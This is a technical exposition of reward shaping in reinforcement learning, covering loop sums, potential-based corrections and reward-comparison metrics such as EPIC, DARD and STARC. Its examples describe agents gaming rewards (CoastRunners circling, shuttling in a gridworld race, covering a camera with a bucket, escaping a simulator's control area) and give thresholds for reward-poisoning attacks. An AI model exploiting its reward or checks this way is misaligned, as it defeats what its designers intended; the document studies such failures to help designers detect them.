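For a fixed reward function, these are the conditions in Theorem 3.2 of Skalse and colleagues, with Ψ set to the best return under the combined reward. Forbes and colleagues use the doubled reward, where F = R, to prove that their class is larger than the potential-based one. The bonus total then depends on the agent's actions whenever the base return does. ADOPS leaves this bonus unchanged because it is already harmless.

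The ideal version needs the optimal values, which are unknown during training. The practical version uses two running estimates for the agent's current policy, one for the base reward and one for the bonuses. Forbes and colleagues prove that the practical version keeps the best policies if these values are exact and training settles only on stable policies. A policy is unstable if changing its action in a single state gives another policy that is better under any mixture of the two. When the values are estimated, the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are.

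They tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents seldom score without an exploration bonus. The bonus came from random network distillation (RND), which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. RND can distort the agent's goals, and in this game it leads to a behavior known as "dancing with skulls", in which the agent seeks out danger.

The potential-based methods did badly. The worst was the earlier method, which subtracts all the bonuses on the last step of an episode. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of up to 4,500 steps, the final penalty can be more than 10¹⁹ times the size of an early bonus. Agents trained this way learned to stand still and never scored. Reward matching worked best with a delay of one step, but over ten runs of each version it still scored significantly less than plain RND (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031). In the PIES runs, the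 bonus faded to zero by the middle of training. Scores were good at first but fell as the bonus faded and never recovered.

Three versions of ADOPS, with 20 runs each, all clearly beat PIES (p < 0.0001 for each) and had higher average scores than plain RND. Only one was significantly better than RND (p = 0.038). In that version, the correction starts at zero and grows during training as the value estimates improve. The p-value of 0.038 is weak evidence of an advantage over RND, because three versions were compared with the same baseline and the result comes from a single game. There is much stronger evidence that ADOPS is more practical in long episodes than later subtracting every bonus.

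### Assumptions and permitted changes

The table assumes that potentials are bounded and meet the conditions at the end of an episode.

| What the designer knows or can rely on | Changes that keep the best policies |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the transition probabilities or the base reward | Only potential-based shaping |
| Which transitions are possible, where the agent might control which successor it reaches | Still only potential-based shaping |
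| The exact transition probabilities, but not the base reward | Potential-based shaping and redistribution among random successors |
| The base reward, but not the transition probabilities | Potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive constant, among others |
| Both the probabilities and the base reward | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal, even if it reorders the others |
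| Both, with a Boltzmann-rational agent | Only potential-based shaping and redistribution |
| A clock that the agent can't influence | Potentials that change over time |
| An agent that adds the current potential back when choosing | Potentials that depend on the action |
| A record of past bonuses | Any bonus that doesn't depend on later actions, if the agent repays it in full with an adjustment for discounting |
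| Accurate values for the base reward and the bonuses, and training that ends in a stable policy | Any bonus, after a correction wherever it would change which actions are best |

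## What does a non-zero loop sum say about an agent's incentives?

A designer can use a loop sum to find a hidden incentive only by comparing it with the intended reward. A cleaning robot that tours a flat, empties its bin at the dock and starts again should get some reward on every round. If it gets 1 unit per gram of dust and picks up 20 grams per tour, the loop sums to 20, and repeating it is what the designer wants. If the robot can also tip its bin out on the carpet and vacuum up the same 20 grams, that loop sums to 20 too, although the flat ends up no cleaner.

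Subtracting the base reward distinguishes the two loops. If the designer wants to reward removing dust from the flat, the base reward R sums to 20 on the tour but to 0 on the loop that recycles the dust. The difference between the reward used and the reward intended, F = R′ − R, therefore sums to 0 on the tour and to 20 on the recycling loop. F is an unintended error in the designer's reward, but the loop theory applies to it just as it does to a deliberate bonus.

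### Laps and shuttling

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small boat race in which two kinds of loop earn exactly the same reward per step. The track is a ring of eight squares, and every second square has an arrow. The boat gets 3 whenever it enters an arrow square clockwise and loses 1 on every step. It can sail round the track, as intended, or repeatedly enter an arrow square and step back. The researchers score the boat by its clockwise laps minus its anticlockwise laps, but the agent never sees this score.

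The table counts a lap as worth 4 units of base reward.

| Loop | Steps | Reward used | Base reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clockwise lap | 8 | 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Onto an arrow square and back | 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both loops average a reward of 0.5 per step. The rewards also come in the same order, 2 and then −1, so discounting can't separate the loops either. The agent therefore has no reward incentive to prefer laps. Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep learning agents on this race, and both learned to shuttle instead of completing it. The researchers attribute this to the reward not being potential-based.

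The differences in the table depend on the units of the base reward. If a lap counted as 1 instead of 4, the difference would be 3 on the lap and 1 on the shuttle, and the honest lap would look like the worse fault. Multiplying a base reward by a positive constant doesn't change its best policies, so the designer can choose any positive scale. The useful check is whether a single scale makes the difference zero on every loop. Here the difference on the lap is zero only if a lap counts as 4, but no scale can turn the shuttle's base reward of 0 into 1.

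### When circling beats finishing

An added reward with a positive loop sum doesn't always make circling worthwhile. Klassen's line of four states has a prize of 100 and a bonus of 3 for moving forward. Each round of one step back and one forward has a base sum of −2 and an F sum of 3, so the agent gains 1. If the forward bonus were 1.5, F would still fail the loop test, but the agent would lose 0.5 each round and would do best to go straight to the goal.

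Without discounting, a net gain of +1 per round is enough to spoil the task, because the agent can circle first and still collect the 100. If an episode lasts at most 100 steps, an agent that goes straight to the goal earns 106, while one that makes 48 extra rounds and finishes on the last step earns 154.

Discounting makes the delay expensive. Suppose the agent is in the last state before the goal. A round gives it −1 now and 2 one step later, which is worth 2γ − 1. It also postpones the prize by two steps, which lowers its value from 100 to 100γ². The round is worth making only if

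2γ − 1 > 100(1 − γ²).

If one round is worth making, so is the next, and the agent never finishes. Dividing the condition for one round by 1 − γ² gives an equivalent condition: the value of looping forever, (2γ − 1)/(1 − γ²), must exceed 100. This holds when γ is above about 0.995.

| γ | Gain from one round | Cost of delaying the prize | Value of looping for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 19 | 4.2 |
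| 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.99 | 49.2 |
| 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.9975 | 99.2 |
| 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.798 | 124.2 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.1999 | 499.2 |

The plain loop sum is +1 in every row. A designer who tests the reward with γ = 0.99 will find that the best policy goes to the goal. If a colleague later keeps the same reward but raises γ to 0.999 to make the agent more far-sighted, the best policy is to move back and forth beside the goal forever.

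### Sign, size and location

In an undiscounted task, the sign of F's sum around a loop shows whether F encourages or discourages repeating that loop. A negative sum is harmless if no good policy uses the loop. *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* (2025) describes agents that learn to route traffic through a computer network, with a reward that includes a penalty of 100 for every cycle detected in a time step. A shortest path never contains a cycle, so the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged. It also made learning much faster on a six-node network.

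The same kind of penalty would be harmful where the task itself is a loop. If the can-collecting robot lost 100 every time it returned to a full battery, it might do better to stop searching for cans.

The sign of a signed loop's sum shows which of two routes the change favours. With discounting, the designer can learn little from the sign of a single loop's sum and has to compare loops through the same state instead.

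How strongly a loop sum affects an agent's incentives also depends on the loop's length and on what the agent gives up to go around it. In the gridworld boat race, the lap has four times the total reward of the shuttle but takes four times as long, so neither is more attractive. On Klassen's line, F adds 3 per round, but step penalties subtract 2 and each round delays the prize.

The loop's location shows which decisions the change could affect, but not which arrow has the wrong number. Comparing several loops can narrow down the cause. On Klassen's line, all three there-and-back loops have an F sum of 3, which suggests that the designer forgot to penalize backward steps rather than mistyped one number.

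Loops with equal sums can still differ in importance. At γ = 0.999, an agent that starts at the left end of the line does best to walk right, since it earns 2 on each step. It then shuttles between the two states nearest the goal and ignores the other loops.

### How much error the best policy can tolerate

A hand-made reward will rarely match a potential exactly, so a designer needs to know how large a mismatch is safe. Suppose F consists of a potential-based term plus a leftover of at most ε in size on every step, and γ is below 1. Only the leftover can affect the agent's choice, and it can change the return of any policy by at most

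ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

The best return available after each action therefore also moves by at most ε/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the best action loses this amount and the second-best action gains it. The best action therefore stays best in every state where its lead was more than

2ε/(1 − γ).

For an action that leads by 1 unit, this allows a leftover per step of just under 0.05 at γ = 0.9, 0.005 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0005 at γ = 0.999.

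*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) derives the same threshold for an attacker who tampers with an agent's rewards, even one who watches the agent's value estimates and adapts each change to them. It also shows that an attacker who can change each reward by more than (1 + γ)/2 times the lead can always make the agent prefer the weaker action. With γ = 0.99 and a lead of 1, changes below 0.005 never reverse the agent's choice, and an attacker allowed more than 0.995 can always reverse it. Between those two levels, the outcome depends on where the changes fall.

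When the lead is too small for the guarantee, the agent may switch to another policy, but under the base reward the new policy can be worse than the old one by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). This is because the new policy is at least as good under the altered reward, and the alteration moves each policy's return by at most ε/(1 − γ). A proof in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) uses the same 2ε/(1 − γ) term to account for a small, deliberate change that the learning method makes to the rewards.

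The bound can be much stricter than necessary. On Klassen's line with γ = 0.99, the potentials −4.5, −3, −1.5 and 0, with 0 at the goal, leave at most 1.5 of the designer's bonus unexplained on any step. For a leftover of that size, the bound requires a lead of 300. The smallest lead on the line is about 3.9, so the bound guarantees nothing, even though finishing is still the best policy. A guarantee would require a leftover below about 0.02, but the best policy changes only when the forward bonus exceeds about 4, which corresponds to a leftover of about 2.

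The bound is a hundred times too strict here because it covers the case where the leftover helps one action and hurts the other at every future step. A designer can use it to show that a small mismatch is harmless, but a mismatch that exceeds the bound may be harmless too.

### Non-zero sums that change nothing

A loop check can flag a route that the agent can't take, because designers often write reward formulas that give a number for every pair of states, including pairs with no move between them. Jenner and colleagues assign rewards only to allowed transitions. In their example, a two-by-two grid, the agent can't move directly between the two left squares, and it can move down but not up between the two right squares.

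Suppose a formula gives a reward of 1 for each clockwise step in this grid and −1 for each anticlockwise step. A clockwise lap would sum to 4, but the agent can't complete one because one side is blocked. Every loop it can make sums to zero, so on the moves available to it the reward is a harmless potential difference. Likewise, a non-zero loop sum doesn't affect the agent's incentives if the loop is behind a locked door or in any other part of the graph that the agent can't reach from where it starts.

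Sometimes the agent can enter a loop but can't steer itself round it, as in the earlier coin-flip example, where the gain from heads and the loss from tails cancel on average.

In other cases the agent can repeat the loop at will, but the extra reward is too small to matter, as on Klassen's line at γ = 0.99. A constant bonus in an endless task makes the loop sum non-zero but doesn't change the agent's choices, however large the bonus is. For example, adding 1,000 to the can-collecting robot's reward at every step would change none of its choices.

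An experiment with agents that work on images shows that a loop with a positive reward sum can have a modest effect. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) divides each task into subgoals, uses a program to check what share of them is complete, and compares two rewards. The incremental reward is based on changes in that share, so losing a subgoal and regaining it adds no net reward. The cumulative reward gives the whole share again at every step.

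Suppose a subgoal makes up a fifth of the task and the agent completes it at step 4 of 20. The incremental reward gives 0.2 once, while the cumulative reward gives 0.2 at each of 17 steps, or 3.4 in total. The agent can collect most of that by doing nothing, so standing still is a loop with a positive sum. But completing further subgoals raises the reward at every later step, so the cumulative reward still encourages progress. In tests on 500 episodes, agents trained with the cumulative reward didn't just stand still, but their rate of full completion was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of agents trained with the incremental reward.

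### The CoastRunners boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a loop that took over an agent's behaviour. In the video game CoastRunners, people try to finish a boat race quickly and, if possible, ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, and the researchers used this score as the agent's reward.

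The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Its score was still 20% higher on average than human players' scores, and higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

If the base reward is for finishing the race, one circuit of the lagoon has a base sum of zero or less, and the points for the three targets make up F. DeepMind (2020) describes the case as one where the shaping reward was not potential-based and so changed the best policy. The loop closes only because the targets reappear. If they stayed down, the agent could collect each target's points only once and would then have to move on.

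The layout of the course also matters. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) say the agent probably would not have learned to circle on a track without the lagoon. A scoring rule that is harmless on one map can therefore fail badly on another, so a designer has to check the loops again whenever the environment changes.

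Dharna and colleagues also report a loop with a positive sum in StarCraft II, a war game in which they trained teams of agents to fight small battles. The agents earned reward for damaging enemy units or their shields. One type of unit can regrow its shield, so the agents learned to leave such units alive, wait for the shields to recover and hit them again. As with the bicycle, the agents gained reward for movement in one direction and lost none for movement in the other. Subtracting a point for every shield point regained would bring the loop sum to zero.

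An agent that repeats its actions hasn't necessarily found a loop that yields a net reward. *DeLoop* (2026) defines looping as repeating an earlier tool call, such as a search, with the same inputs and the same result. In one example, a language model agent is counting clusters of servers that are online. It searches for an unvisited server three times and gets the same coordinates each time, because it never marks that server as visited. This failure can explain the repeated calls without any reward for repetition.

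Habits from training data can also produce loops. In an experiment in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), a model learns from example routes through a graph, one in a thousand of which goes back and forth between two points. In most of the routes the trained model generates, the probability of turning back rises with each visit to the turning point, until the loop is almost certain to continue. The examples are enough to cause this, even if the loop brings no reward. To find out whether a looping agent is responding to its reward, the designer has to add up the reward around the loop and compare it with the reward for the alternatives.

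### Incentives without a loop

An agent may need to exploit a fault only once. In another environment from Leike and colleagues, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal, loses 1 per step and has a box in its way. The short route pushes the box against a wall or into a corner, where the agent can't move it back, while the longer route leaves the box movable. A hidden score subtracts 5 or 10 points for a stuck box, but the reward doesn't, and both trained agents ignored the box's position.

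No ordinary loop contains the harmful push, because the agent can never return to the state before it. The designer can still detect the problem with a signed loop, by merging the end states and comparing the two routes. F gives the short route 5 or 10 more than the other. This comparison works only if the base reward already includes the penalty for a stuck box.

The StarCraft agents also found an exploit that comparing rewards would not reveal. In early experiments without shaping, the agents' rewards rose, and the researchers thought training was going well until they looked at the agents' behaviour. According to Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, the agents had learned to run out of the area where the simulator let them control their units. The simulator then handed the units back to the game's own AI, which was fairly competent and fought the battles for them.

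This exploit takes a single exit, with no loop to repeat. The researchers did want to reward winning, so F could be zero on every transition. The fault was in the simulator, and the researchers fixed it by changing what happens at the boundary.

Other exploits never return to an earlier state. Dharna and colleagues describe a game of hide-and-seek on a plane that at first had no edges. The hiding team learned to pick up a piece of wall and run backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. Each step took them somewhere new, so a check of closed loops would have found nothing. The researchers put walls around the playing area and added a penalty for leaving it.

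An agent can stay in one place while its state keeps changing. Whidden, whose account appears in the same collection, trained an agent to play Pokémon Red with a bonus for each screen that differed enough from all the earlier ones. The agent stopped in the first town to watch the animated water and flowers, which kept producing new combinations. The bonus depends on every screen the agent has saved, and each bonus adds another screen to that record, so the full state never repeats even though the behavior looks like a loop. Whidden solved the problem by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new.

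For a similar reason, text generation has no closed routes. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe the usual setup, in which each state contains the whole text so far and the reward typically comes only at the end. An incentive to flatter the reader would then appear as a higher final reward for some texts, and only comparing finished texts could reveal it.

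The base reward may contain the same fault as the reward used. In the tomato garden of Leike and colleagues, the agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered. It can also put a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered, and both trained agents did this. The researchers could see the fault because their hidden score counted the plants that really had water. If a designer had based the base reward on the same view through the bucket, F would have been zero everywhere.

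The CoastRunners researchers at OpenAI were in a similar position, because they had assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race. If they had used the score as their base reward, the difference between the total and base rewards would have summed to zero around every loop, even while the boat circled the lagoon. They could have found the problem only by looking at loops in the total reward and asking whether anyone would want the boat to repeat them.

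## How can the loop part of a reward be measured and compared?

A loop sum describes one loop, and even a small maze has hundreds of loops. To summarise a whole reward, a designer can subtract the potential-based term that fits it best and examine the remainder, which is the loop part.

### The best-fitting potential

Suppose a triangle of states in an undiscounted task has rewards of 4 for A → B, 3 for B → C and −1 for C → A. The loop sum is 6, so no potential fits all three arrows. A spanning tree would give potentials of 0, 4 and 7, which fit the first two arrows exactly and leave a misfit of 6 on the third. Least squares instead minimises the sum of squared misfits, which gives Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 2 and Φ(C) = 3.

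| Arrow | Reward | Difference in potential | Loop part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B → C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C → A | −1 | −3 | 2 |

The squared misfits now add up to 12, compared with 36 for the tree, and no other potentials give a smaller sum. Raising Φ(s) slightly increases the misfits on arrows out of s and decreases those on arrows into s. At the minimum, the effects of these changes on the sum of squares must cancel, so the misfits entering each state have the same total as those leaving it. On a triangle, every arrow therefore has the same misfit, a third of the loop sum.

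The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the reward (14 + 12 = 26), so the loop part makes up 12/26, or 46%, of the reward by this measure. This percentage can mislead, because adding a large harmless potential would shrink it without changing the loop part. The size of the loop part itself, 2 per step, is safer to report.

### The discounted split

Jenner and colleagues extend the split to discounted rewards on finite graphs. By their Theorem 7, every reward is the sum of a potential-based term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and a reward with zero divergence, and there is only one way to split it. The divergence of R at a state s is

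div R(s) = (1/ν(s)) × [total of wR on arrows out of s − γ × total of wR on arrows into s],

where w is a positive weight for each arrow and ν(s) a positive weight for each state. The condition div R = 0 is the balance condition from the triangle, with weights and a discount factor added. The state weights only rescale the divergence, so they don't affect the split.

The potential itself is unique if γ is below 1 and every state lies on a loop (Corollary 8). A designer can find it by solving one linear equation per state, which sets the divergence of the potential-based term equal to that of R.

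With γ = 0.9, the triangle has no loop part. If the divergence is zero, the leftover on each arrow must be 0.9 times the leftover on the arrow before it. After a full circuit, each leftover would have to equal 0.729 times itself, so it must be zero. This agrees with the earlier finding that any three rewards on a single discounted loop come from a potential.

An extra arrow makes a loop part possible. In the earlier example with potentials 0, 10 and 20, the correct reward for B → A was −10. Setting it to −9 favoured shuttling between A and B by about 5.26 units. The error is 1 on a single arrow, but least squares spreads it over all four arrows in a way that depends on the weights.

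| Weight on B → A (other arrows have weight 1) | A → B | B → C | C → A | B → A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.03 | −0.07 | −0.06 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.17 | −0.35 | −0.32 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.30 | −0.63 | −0.57 | 0.10 |

The three rows differ only by potential-based terms, so each favours shuttling by the same 5.26 units. But in the last row the faulty arrow has the smallest leftover of the four. When the weights are visit counts, a fault on the transition that the agent uses most can therefore look like a fault everywhere else.

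Equal weights don't solve the problem in continuous tasks because what counts as uniform depends on how the designer describes the states and actions, as Jenner and colleagues point out. For example, equal weights over a distance in metres would split the reward differently from equal weights over the logarithm of that distance.

### Finding the most profitable loop

If the designer knows the whole graph, standard algorithms such as Bellman–Ford, best known for finding shortest routes, can detect any loop with a positive sum. Bellman–Ford gives every state a score of 0, then sweeps through the arrows. Whenever the score of s plus the reward on an arrow from s to s′ exceeds the score of s′, the algorithm raises the score of s′ to that total and records the arrow.

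In a graph with n states and no positive loop, the scores stop rising within n − 1 sweeps, because the best route to a state never needs to visit any state twice. If a score still rises in sweep n, the graph has a positive loop, and following the recorded arrows backwards leads to it. On the triangle, the first sweep raises B to 4, C to 7 and A to 6, and each later sweep adds 6 to all three.

If the scores settle, the reward on every arrow from s to s′ is at most the score of s′ minus the score of s. These differences sum to zero around any loop, so no loop can have a positive sum.

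With m arrows, the search takes at most about n × m steps. That is 36,000 for the open grid of 100 squares and 360 transitions, but 4 trillion for a million states with four arrows each. Checking only whether F is a potential difference takes far fewer steps with a spanning tree, because each arrow is examined just once.

Finding the loop with the highest total is harder. If the agent can repeat a positive loop, there is no highest total, and if it may visit each state only once, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. The highest mean reward per step is much easier to find. Richard Karp published an algorithm for it in 1978. It starts from a root that leads to every other state and calculates D_k(s), the highest total on any route of exactly k steps from the root to s, for every k from 0 to n. Then

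highest mean = max over s of min over k < n of [D_n(s) − D_k(s)]/(n − k),

leaving out any case where no such route exists. On the triangle with root A, only A itself is exactly three steps away, with D₃(A) = 6 and D₀(A) = 0. The highest mean is therefore 6/3 = 2. Karp's algorithm also takes about n × m steps, but it has to store about n² numbers.

The designer has to decide which reward to search. In the gridworld boat race, the total reward has a mean of 0.5 on both the honest lap and the shuttle, so Karp's algorithm can't separate them. If the designer subtracts the base reward first, the lap's mean drops to 0 and the shuttle's stays at 0.5.

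With discounting, the designer can treat F as the only reward and use ordinary planning methods to find the highest and lowest totals from each state. In the example with the faulty arrow, the totals from B are about −4.74 and −10, so F gives shuttling an advantage of about 5.26 units. The usual method, value iteration, multiplies its error by a factor of γ in each sweep. At γ = 0.99, cutting the error to 1% of its starting size takes about 460 sweeps, however many states there are.

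### Estimating the loop part from samples

Nobody can list all the states of a robot or a video game. A designer can instead train a neural network to output a potential for any state, using sampled transitions to minimise the average of

[F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′) + Φ(s)]².

The potential of every end state should be held at 0, for the same reasons as in shaping. The remaining error estimates the loop part, weighting each transition by how often it appears in the sample.

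The error can be small just because the sample lacks part of a loop. On the ring of eight squares with γ = 1, the potentials 0 to 7 fit the data perfectly if one of the eight passages is missing. Longer loops are more likely to have gaps. If a sample contains each transition with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it has only a 12% chance of containing all of a 20-step loop.

In a continuous state space, an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the sampled episodes are chains without loops. A flexible enough network could then fit any reward on them, including the bicycle's bonus. The fitting error is informative only if the network gives similar potentials to similar states, so the designer should measure it on transitions held out from training.

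The opposite mistake happens when different states look the same. Suppose a robot's camera can't distinguish two corridors with true potentials of 0 and 5. A walk from the first to the second looks like a closed loop with a sum of 5, although the reward is harmless. Adding the robot's history to the state can separate the corridors, but too much history also hides real loops.

Noise also accumulates along a loop. If each reward has an independent error with standard deviation 0.1, the plain sum has a standard deviation of 0.2 over 4 steps and 1 over 100 steps. A consistent error of 0.1 per step adds up faster, reaching 10 over 100 steps.

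With discounting, short loops can be harder to judge than long ones, because repeating a loop forever also repeats its errors. At γ = 0.99, an independent error of 0.1 per transition gives the value of a two-step loop repeated forever a standard deviation of about 7, compared with about 1 for a 100-step loop.

When a designer searches many loops for the worst one, noise can be mistaken for a real loop sum. Among a few hundred independent estimates whose true values are all zero, the largest will typically be nearly three standard deviations too high. A designer who finds a suspicious loop this way should measure it again on new data.

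*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) tested a fit of this kind as a baseline called NPEC (nearest point in equivalence class). NPEC uses gradient descent to find the potential-based term and positive scale that bring one reward as close as possible to another, then reports the remaining difference on a scale from 0 to 1. In a simple task where an agent moves along a line, two of the rewards differed only by potential-based shaping, so the correct answer was 0, but NPEC gave 0.58. The full set of comparisons for that task took 31 hours. The error arose because gradient descent did not reach the exact minimum, where NPEC ignores potentials completely.

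### Splitting value errors instead of rewards

Zhang, Tang and Lan (2026), in *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics*, apply least squares to a different quantity. A learning agent often keeps an estimate V(s) of the return it can expect from each state. The temporal-difference error compares that estimate with what the next step reveals:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

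Zhang and colleagues treat δ as a 1-cochain, which in topology is a rule that assigns a number to each arrow. They fit δ with u(s′) − γu(s), where u assigns a number to each state, and call the remainder the topological residual. They interpret a large residual as a sign that the states omit something that affects what happens next.

This does not test whether shaping is harmless, although the formulas look alike. The shaping formula discounts the potential of the next state, while this one discounts the potential of the current state. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent can stay in a state with u = 0 or move to a state with u = 10 and remain there. If a designer used u(s′) − γu(s) as a shaping reward, moving would earn 10 at first and then 1 per step, for a discounted total of 19, while staying would earn nothing. With the standard shaping formula, both plans have a total of 0.

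The residual also measures errors in the agent's values, and these errors can vanish while a loop still gives a net reward. If an agent circles the triangle forever and has learned its returns exactly, δ = 0 on every arrow, whatever the rewards are. The residual cannot detect potential-based shaping once the agent has adapted to it, because shaping lowers the true value of each state by Φ(s) and δ is then the same as before.

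Zhang and colleagues first checked the split on a ring of ten states with γ = 0.99. When they built the rewards from their own formula, the residual fell to zero within numerical precision. When they added 0.1 to the reward on one arrow, the residual settled at a positive value, as the theory predicts.

They then built a learning method on it, HodgeFlow Policy Search (HFPS), and tested it on five control tasks with a hidden memory. The agent could choose to repeat its last command but could not observe what that command was. HFPS had the highest average return during training on all five tasks and the highest final return on three. On LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, HFPS had a final return of 146, while three methods with memory reached 154 to 169. In 15 further tests with ordinary, noisy or delayed observations, HFPS beat the strongest baseline during training in 13 and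 on final return in 9.

These results provide little evidence about the discounted split. According to the appendix, the version Zhang and colleagues ran fits the undiscounted difference u(s′) − u(s). It also limits large errors, blends the fitted part with the original error and rescales the result. Any of these steps could have contributed to the gains.

### Removing the potential by averaging

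Designers often need to compare two rewards, such as a learned reward model and the reward it is supposed to reproduce. Comparing them number by number doesn't work, because a potential-based term can make equivalent rewards look completely different. Gleave and colleagues avoid this with EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which puts each reward into a standard form without fitting anything:

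C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here A is a random action, and S and S′ are independent random states. If R contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the average reward for leaving s contains −Φ(s), so subtracting that average removes the potential of s. Adding γ times the average reward for leaving s′ removes the potential of s′. The last term cancels the remaining constant.

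EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that agree up to scale and 1 for exact opposites. EPIC gave a distance of less than 0.001 for the equivalent rewards that NPEC placed 0.58 apart.

Gleave and colleagues also used it to measure how far learned rewards in a maze were from the true reward. They calculated each distance with data from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two, then trained new agents on each reward. An agent trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2.

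| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixed data | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
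| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance went with a good return, including in a second maze with the wall in a different place. Mirage is a reward that the researchers designed as a trap. It equals the true reward except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. The random policy rarely went there and the expert almost never did, so Mirage looked better than any learned reward on their data, and the problem showed up only on the mixed data.

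The EPIC distance also limits how much an agent can lose under a reward R by following the best policy for another reward. The loss is at most 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) times the distance, where ‖R‖ is the size of R and K measures how much more often some transitions occur under the best policies than in the sample. With 100 states, 4 actions and uniform sampling, K can be as large as 40,000. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is then 64 million times ‖R‖, so the experiments are better evidence for EPIC than this bound.

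Adding a constant to the reward for every transition also leaves the correlation unchanged. The EPIC distance between the rewards with and without this bonus would therefore be 0, even in a task that ends, where the bonus can do harm.

### Transitions that can't happen

EPIC's averages include moves between every pair of states, even impossible ones, and this can stop it from removing all of the potential. Suppose the triangle's rewards are the pure potential differences 2, 1 and −3, and the reward function returns 0 for the six impossible moves. With γ = 1 and uniform averages, the standard form should be 0 on every arrow, but because of the made-up zeros it is 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33. These values still sum to zero around the triangle, so they are as harmless as the original rewards.

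Gleave and colleagues include impossible moves deliberately, because a move that is impossible in training may be possible later. For a learned reward model, though, the values on such moves are close to arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Their alternative, DARD (dynamics-aware reward distance), uses a model of the environment to draw S′ from the states that can follow s, and S″ from those that can follow s′:

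C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that was correct on possible moves and random on impossible ones. DARD gave it a distance of 0 from the true reward, while EPIC gave 0.64 on data from a random policy. In a robot arm task, agents trained on a reward learned from preferences had a return of 33, while those trained on a reward learned from reward labels had a return of 82. EPIC wrongly placed the preference reward slightly closer to the true reward (0.165 versus 0.182), while DARD correctly placed the label reward closer (0.050 versus 0.064).

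DARD still evaluates some unlikely moves, because S″ follows s′ and may not be able to follow S′. It also depends on the transitions staying the same after training, and it is sensitive to noise where neighbouring transitions all have nearly equal rewards.

Jenner and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that DARD can change more than the potential part of a reward. Its last term depends on the states at both ends of a move and in general isn't a potential-shaping term. On the undiscounted triangle with rewards 4, 3 and −1, each state has one possible successor, so the four terms cancel and DARD's standard form is 0 everywhere, which erases the loop sum of 6.

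The zero-divergence reward in Theorem 7 avoids both problems. It uses only the arrows in the graph and differs from the original reward only by a potential-based term. Jenner and colleagues show that it also has the smallest weighted sum of squares of any reward that potential-based shaping can produce from the original. Its drawback is that it requires solving for a potential at every state. In large tasks, this means fitting the potential approximately, which brings the same difficulties as in NPEC.

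### Random outcomes and the ranking of policies

None of these standard forms removes redistribution, the harmless kind of change in which gains and losses cancel over an action's random outcomes, and this can hide a real disagreement between two rewards. Suppose two rewards both give 5,000 for heads and −5,000 for tails on a fair coin, but the first adds 1 for each flip and the second subtracts 1. They are almost perfectly correlated, so the EPIC distance between them is close to 0, yet flipping is worthwhile under the first and a mistake under the second.

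Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that remove potentials and redistribution together. One way to do it starts with any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and calculates the return V(s) that π would earn from each state under R. The standard form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = average over S′ of [R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)].

This is potential-based shaping with V as the potential, followed by an average over the action's possible outcomes. In the coin example, the 5,000s cancel and the disagreement over flipping remains. STARC then divides each standard form by its size and measures the distance between the results.

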